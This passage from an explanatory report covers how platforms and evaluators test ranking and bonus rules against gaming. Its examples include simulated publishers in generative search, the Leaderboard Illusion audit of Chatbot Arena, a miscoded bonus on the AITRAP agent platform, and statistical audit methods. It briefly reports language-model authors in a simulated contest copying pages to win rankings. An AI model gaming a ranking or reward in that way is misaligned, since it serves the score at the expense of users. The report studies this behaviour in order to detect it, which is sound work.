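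The theory covers only small changes around one point, so it does not rule out a very different strategy that works better. The simulation has one engine and one group of authors, all language models. A longer run stayed stable from the fifth round to the eighth, but human authors with months to experiment might behave differently.

### Simulating publishers and whole platforms

Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, represent pages and the user's question as points in a square, without any text. The engine's answer is an average of the pages nearest to the question, sometimes mixed with the engine's own knowledge, so the answer moves when publishers move their pages. At each step, one of five publishers moves its page if this raises its payoff, which is its share of the citations minus a penalty for distance from its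 original page. They ran 500 simulations of up to 1,000 steps for each setting.

The study compared three ways of sharing citations. Under winner-takes-all, the page closest to the answer gets everything, and play almost never settled. The other two rules give every page a share that falls as its distance from the answer grows, one along a straight line and the other along a smooth curve. When the engine used all five pages, play settled under both. When it used only the nearest few, as many real engines do, play settled less often.

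Only the straight-line rule comes with a proof that publishers will eventually stop making changes, and the proof requires the engine to use every page. In that case, whenever a publisher gains from a change, a single number for the whole market rises by exactly the same amount. Because that number has an upper limit, the changes must eventually stop if publishers ignore tiny gains.

Play may also settle under the straight-line and curved rules because publishers have little reason to keep editing. Suppose one page is at a distance of 0.1 from the answer and the other four are at 0.3. With the settings used in the simulations, the best page gets 24% of the citations under the straight-line rule and 23% under the curve, compared with an average of 20% per page. Winner-takes-all gives the best page 100%. It also produced more relevant answers and citations in most settings, although play rarely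 settled.

The simulations need little computation, so they can explore many settings, and they can reveal cycles that a short contest would miss. But Dekel and colleagues did not compare the publishers' movements with those of real authors. They also assume that a publisher can place a page anywhere, while a real author has to find words with the desired effect.

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a whole platform. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with simulated viewers, creators and videos. A new video is first shown about 100 times, then about 500 times if it does well, and may be promoted widely after that. A tester can replace one policy and leave the rest of the simulation unchanged.

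In one experiment, the platform used a language model to predict trends and promote videos early. Average viewing time rose from 9.66 to 9.79 seconds, but an index of inequality in views, where 0 means an equal spread and 1 means that one video gets everything, rose from 0.886 to 0.964. A contest over a single query could not reveal this side effect. To study gaming, a tester could use a twin to check whether a flood of copies in the trial pool takes exposure from creators who never copied. The tester would have to add creators who look for loopholes, because those in the twin mainly follow posting plans.

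Zhang and colleagues checked whether the twin reproduces familiar patterns, such as a few creators earning most of the money, rather than whether it predicts a real platform's figures. This is weak validation, since the twin assigns a small group of creators most of the output and attention from the start. A platform with its own records can run a stronger test by setting up the twin as the site was before an earlier rule change, making the same change and comparing the prediction with what happened.

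### When play settles and when it doesn't

When a contest settles, it shows only that these players found no better move. The outcome may still be bad. The Gemma authors' copying, for example, leveled off with about half of the results duplicated. Even without manipulation, a settled ranking may not be the best for users. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben-Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) found that adding randomness can sometimes serve users better than ranking strictly by relevance.

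The contest may also have settled because the players ran out of ideas. To check this, the tester can save the settled state, add a newcomer that uses a different model or the strongest known manipulation, and let the contest continue. If the newcomer wins and the others copy it, the contest had settled because of the players' limits, not the rule. The tester should also repeat the contest from several starting points, in case the rule has more than one equilibrium.

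If a contest never settles, the tester should find out whether the pages are cycling or getting steadily worse. In a cycle, the measured harm depends on when the contest stops. Suppose shoppers lose 50 purchases in the first round, 400 in the second and 900 in the third, and the pattern then repeats. The tester would report a harm of 50 if the contest stopped after round 10, but 900 if it stopped after round 12. It is more useful to report the average, 450, and the worst round, 900. If the harm instead grows from round to round, no average will describe it, and the rule will probably do more damage after launch than it did in any round of the test.

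## Auditing the live system and deciding whether it passes

A simulated seller stops when the tester ends the run, but a real seller has a financial reason to keep trying. After launch, people the threat model didn't include can also game the system, and they can share tricks on a forum or buy them. The live bonus rule may also differ from the one that passed the tests, because testers often work from a description of the bonus or a test copy of the code. An audit after launch therefore has to start from what the live system does.

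### Publishing the best of many tries

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of the votes between them. A new model has no votes, so the site has to give it trial exposure. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated April 30, allowed the site to show new and leading models more often than others.

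*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena using records that covered 2 million comparisons and 243 public models. The records left out models that developers were testing privately, so the team collected another 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. It traced 10 private models to Google, 7 to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Developers didn't have to publish every result, so they could test many variants and put only the best on the public leaderboard.

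The counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. The team also never saw the private models' final scores. The audit therefore shows that some developers could choose among many results, but not how much this raised any public score.

Choosing the best result raises a score even if all the variants are identical. Suppose each measurement is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 points too low. A single measurement is right on average. The better of two is too low only if both are, which happens one time in four, so on average it is 2.5 points too high. With ten tries, the best is 5 points too high in all but one case in 1,024. Singh and colleagues proved that, with any random error, the highest score from two or more tries is on average above the true value.

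The paper's formula gives a score a standard error of about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The table shows how far above its true value the highest-scoring of several identical models would land on average at that number of votes, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

| Identical models tested | Excess after 3,000 votes each | Excess after 12,000 votes each |
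|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 7.1 |

Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points for 50 models, from an approximation that runs somewhat high at that number.

Real variants differ in quality, and those differences matter more than luck. When Singh and colleagues simulated models of varying quality, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the same paper still gives 100 points for 10 variants.) A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies that the scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each model had 3,000 votes, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points, and the other 47 would come from picking a model that voters actually prefer.

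The 3 points are gaming, but the 47 are harder to judge. Voters do get a model they like more, as long as the developer releases the one it tested. But a rival that entered only one model would fall behind even if its typical model were just as good.

The team also submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the live site under two names. The entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. It also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In both pairs the margins of error overlap, so neither gap proves a difference in quality, as expected for the identical pair. The tactic exploits this noise by letting a developer publish the 1,069 and withdraw the 1,052. With margins of about 21 points on either side, the higher of two identical entries' scores would be about 6 points too high on average.

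Each entry also brings in data, just as each copied listing brings in displays. Singh and colleagues received 5.9% of users' prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three. To test the value of such data, they trained three versions of a small model. Raising the share of training examples from the site from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% on a set of prompts drawn from the site. Its score on a general knowledge test dropped slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. This suggests that the model had adapted to the leaderboard, though another language model judged the wins instead of live voters.

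Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The project grew out of Cohere's complaint that the site showed its models too rarely. This is a reason to check the paper's interpretation, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of choosing the best score.

### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argued that the simulation overstated the gain because the researchers had chosen the spread in quality themselves. LMArena estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes add about 11 points, and that the excess disappears as new votes arrive. It also argued that a benchmark is meant to find a developer's best model. On favoritism, it replied that any developer may test privately, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that large companies test more models because they build more.

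The two sides disagree less about luck than the exchange suggests, since 11 and 17.7 points are fairly close. Fresh votes do remove the luck, as the operators say, but slowly if the early votes stay in the average. In that case, 3,000 fresh votes only halve the excess from the first 3,000. Fresh votes don't address the extra data or the advantage of having many variants to choose from.

They also can't help if the public gets a different model. In April 2025 the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry had been customized for human preference (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the released version to the site and promised to update their policies.

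Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since September 2025 the site has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release, and it removes the mark once the model has enough fresh votes. Under the April 2026 policy, a developer that lists a model before its public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and the site removes the entry if it finds a difference. But a later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately, with no fixed limit on the number. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit, for example three variants at a time, and for the publication of every score.

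### When the code pays something else

The second audit concerns AITRAP, a platform whose announced bonus differed from the one in its code. On the platform, 22 language-model agents earn credits by adding steps to shared lines of reasoning. Each step, called a node, can extend an earlier node or start a branch from it. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) examines nine days of AITRAP's records from October 2026.

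The platform had announced a tenfold reward for continuing a line of reasoning at a depth of four or more, but it typically recorded 285 credits, 2.85 times the basic reward of 100. The 285 consisted of the basic reward, a bonus of 180, and 5 credits that the platform did not yet pay out.

An agent got the bonus only if it met four conditions:

- It had not already continued the same node.
- Nobody else had continued that node either.
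- The node was itself an extension at a depth of four or more, and another agent had created it.
- The node was its creator's first extension of the node above it.

These conditions stopped agents from collecting the bonus by continuing their own work, as intended. But when an agent continued its own node, the node then counted as continued, so neither that agent nor the next one got a bonus. An agent that developed an idea for one more step before others joined in therefore made its node less attractive to them.

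The gap between 10 and 2.85 may exist because the platform calculated the bonus from one basic reward and paid another. The paper gives the basic reward for an extension as 100 credits in one place, but calculates the bonus from a basic reward of 20 elsewhere. Adding 180 credits to 20 makes 200, which is ten times the basic reward. Lei and Lei list several possible explanations, including an error or a delay in updating the documentation, but do not choose between them.

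Their description of the rule went through five versions in three days as other participants found cases that contradicted earlier versions. Some nodes still met all four conditions without earning the bonus, so the rule may have another condition that nobody has identified.

The first author has a serious conflict of interest, because they created and run AITRAP and introduced the rule changes that the paper studies. The paper states that this author operates none of the 22 agents, but also that the author created all four of the paper's example nodes through one of those agents. The finding about the bonus is still more credible than a claim of success would be, because it reflects badly on the platform.

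Code can also implement a scoring rule exactly while the rule itself rewards the wrong thing. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that included a score for how well a model responded to users' corrections. It counted only turns in which a user had corrected the model, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena changed the score on September 30. On October 12 it replaced another score with a similar flaw, which measured how quickly a model recovered from failed commands and gave nothing to models whose commands didn't fail. There is no sign that developers exploited either score, but the flaw had been live for nearly four months.

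### Why before and after can mislead

AITRAP's concentration figures appear to show a successful reform. On October 19, the four leading agents held 97.2% of the total activity score, which is based on credits earned. By October 25, they held 49.4%, or 56.7% if some agents that seemed to share an owner are counted as one.

Between those dates the platform changed its tax on earnings. Two days later it raised the rewards for several kinds of node and changed how the exploring agents choose their next action, which until then had favored extensions by default. Any of these changes could have reduced the share of the top four. The change to how agents choose actions would have altered their behavior even if no reward had changed. Lei and Lei therefore claim only that the drop coincided with the changes.

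The drop also looks smaller when measured across the top ten agents. In three snapshots after the changes, they held 92% to 93% of the score. Nobody saved the top-ten figure from before, but it was at least 97.2%, because the top four alone held that much. So the top ten lost at most about 8 percentage points, and most of the share the top four lost went to the six agents just below them.

Even a single change can mislead if something else happens at the same time. Suppose the craft marketplace introduces an exploration bonus in November, and purchases that shoppers keep rise from 40 per 1,000 searches in October to 46 in December. Some or all of that rise could come from people buying more before Christmas. If the marketplace had left the bonus out of a random half of its 200 product categories, it might have found that kept purchases in those categories rose from 40 to 49. The bonus would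 then have reduced kept purchases by 3 per 1,000 searches.

Platforms also tend to change a rule when its results are at their worst, so some recovery is likely even without the change. Brackin's relisting trial on eBay had both weaknesses.

Rec Room, an online game in which players build rooms for others to visit, had ranked proven rooms so highly that creators complained that nobody could find their new ones. In *Updates to Ranking Algorithms and Fighting Spam*, the company reports that after it adjusted the ranking, more new rooms passed 100 visits soon after publication, roughly the number its system needs to judge a room. It admits that some of the changes also made it too easy for spam to get a boost.

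The company gives no figures for the spam, so the size of the damage is unknown. But the case shows why the number of new rooms that pass 100 visits is a poor test of such a change. A spam room that passes 100 visits adds as much to the count as a good room.

### Checks on the live site

The tester should first write down what the announced rule would award in a few dozen specific cases, then compare this with what the live system awards. The cases should include actions that an ordinary participant might take without thinking about the bonus, such as continuing their own work or relisting a mug to correct a typing error. The first of these examples would have revealed AITRAP's blocked bonus.

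Planting items can produce cases that don't occur naturally. Lei and Lei's first author created three nodes on the live platform, and one of them triggered the first tax refund observed there. Singh and colleagues submitted only two copies of their model, to save voters' time. A marketplace should likewise plant only a few real mugs that it is willing to deliver, and leave larger tests to the simulator.

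The most informative check is to withhold the bonus at random. The marketplace could randomly pick 10% of sellers and give their new listings no bonus for 60 days. If new listings average 620 displays in that time with the bonus and 120 without it, the bonus is worth about 500 displays. At half a cent per display, that is $2.50, so any trick that triggers another bonus for less is profitable.

The lottery should select sellers rather than listings. Otherwise, a seller whose mug misses out on the bonus can post it again and have a 90% chance of getting it the second time. To be fair to the selected sellers, the marketplace can give them the bonus after the 60 days.

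Withholding the bonus from some sellers shows roughly what it is worth to them but not whether it helps shoppers, because shoppers see both kinds of listing in the same results. To measure that, the marketplace has to withhold the bonus from whole categories, as in the Christmas example. The same comparison can measure gaming. If sellers post 8 near-copies per 100 new listings in categories with the bonus and 3 in categories without it, the bonus probably accounts for the extra 5. The tester should also check whether sellers are moving mugs into categories with the bonus, because this would distort the counts in both groups.

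Two other measures are worth recording from before launch. The first is concentration, measured as the share of exposure that goes to the top four owners and to the top ten, with suspected duplicate accounts counted both separately and together. The second is how well boosted items perform after their bonus ends.

Quality can fall after a trial without any cheating, because a trial is another way of choosing the best of many noisy scores. In the earlier example, 8% of the mugs that really sell to 1 shopper in 100 clear the bar of 3 sales in 100 displays. Their sales rate then falls from at least 3% to about 1%. A fall is suspicious only if it is larger than luck would produce, which the tester can calculate from the simulator. Small differences take a lot of data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one group sells to 1.8 shoppers in 100 and another to 2.0, the tester needs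 at least 73,000 displays for each group.

### Setting the limits first

The tester should fix the limits for gain and harm before seeing any results. Lei and Lei instead revised their predictions and thresholds several times during the discussion, so they call their tests exploratory. A platform that has already announced a new bonus will be even more tempted to decide afterwards that the measured harm is acceptable.

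The platform should set the limits from its own figures. A gain of $5 a month per shop may not be worth a seller's time, but it would attract someone who can run a thousand shops automatically. The limit on harm should be well below the bonus's benefit, as measured by the comparison between categories. For example, if the bonus leads to 3% more kept purchases, the platform might tolerate a 1% loss to manipulation.

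The table shows how such limits could work. The first two results are invented, and the third comes from the earlier example in which empty pages received 18 of the 38 places that a variety term gave out.

| Measure | Limit | Result, with 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the best manipulation found | $5 a month | $2 ($1 to $3) | Pass |
| Kept purchases lost to manipulation | 1% | 0.8% (0.2% to 1.4%) | Collect more data |
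| Places given to empty pages | 10% | 47% (32% to 63%) | Fail |

The second result is below its limit, but its interval extends above the limit, so the true loss could be too high. A design should pass only if the whole interval is below the limit on every measure.

### What a clean result means

Suppose the tester lists manipulations, queries and items, draws 300 combinations at random, and finds that none gets an empty page into the top five. If such attacks succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. In general, after n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 failures.

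This calculation requires independent trials. If the 300 attacks are 30 slight rewordings of each of ten pages, and the rewordings of a page all succeed or fail together, the tester has only ten independent trials, and the upper limit is about 26%.

Even a success rate below 1% may leave the system open to an attacker who can try many times. If the true rate is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and with 300 attempts the chance is 95%. An automated agent can make 300 attempts in an afternoon. The tester should therefore compare the limit with the number of attempts the site allows, and consider restricting how often a seller can edit a listing and see its new rank.

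The bound covers only the kinds of attack on the list. If every attack in the sample was a rewritten page, 300 failed attacks are no evidence about fake accounts or attacks invented later. The result also stops applying when the score changes. If any attack succeeds, the tester should repeat the test with a new random sample after the repair, because a repair designed around the old sample will almost certainly pass it.

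### Capping, redesigning or dropping a bonus

A cap makes sense when the bonus helps searchers but some participants collect too much of it. For example, limiting developers to three identical private variants would still leave an excess of 5.4 points from luck, compared with 14.3 for fifty variants. The cap works only if developers can't enter under several names.

If participants can earn the bonus without producing what it was meant to reward, the platform needs a different rule, because a cap only limits the waste. Arena's new score for corrections counts every turn that can be judged, so a model gets credit for being right the first time. For AITRAP, Lei and Lei suggest awarding the bonus for the first continuation by another agent, even if the creator has already continued the node. That would remove the side effect, but an owner with two agents could still collect the bonus by having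 one continue the other's work. The platform would therefore have to test the new rule too.

A platform should drop a bonus if searchers do just as well in the categories without it, or if gaming does more harm than the bonus does good at every size the platform has tried. Rec Room's creators complained when the ranking favored proven rooms, and a marketplace that drops its bonus will face the same complaint from potters with new mugs. It could instead reserve a small share of displays for sellers picked at random, which would not reward copies.
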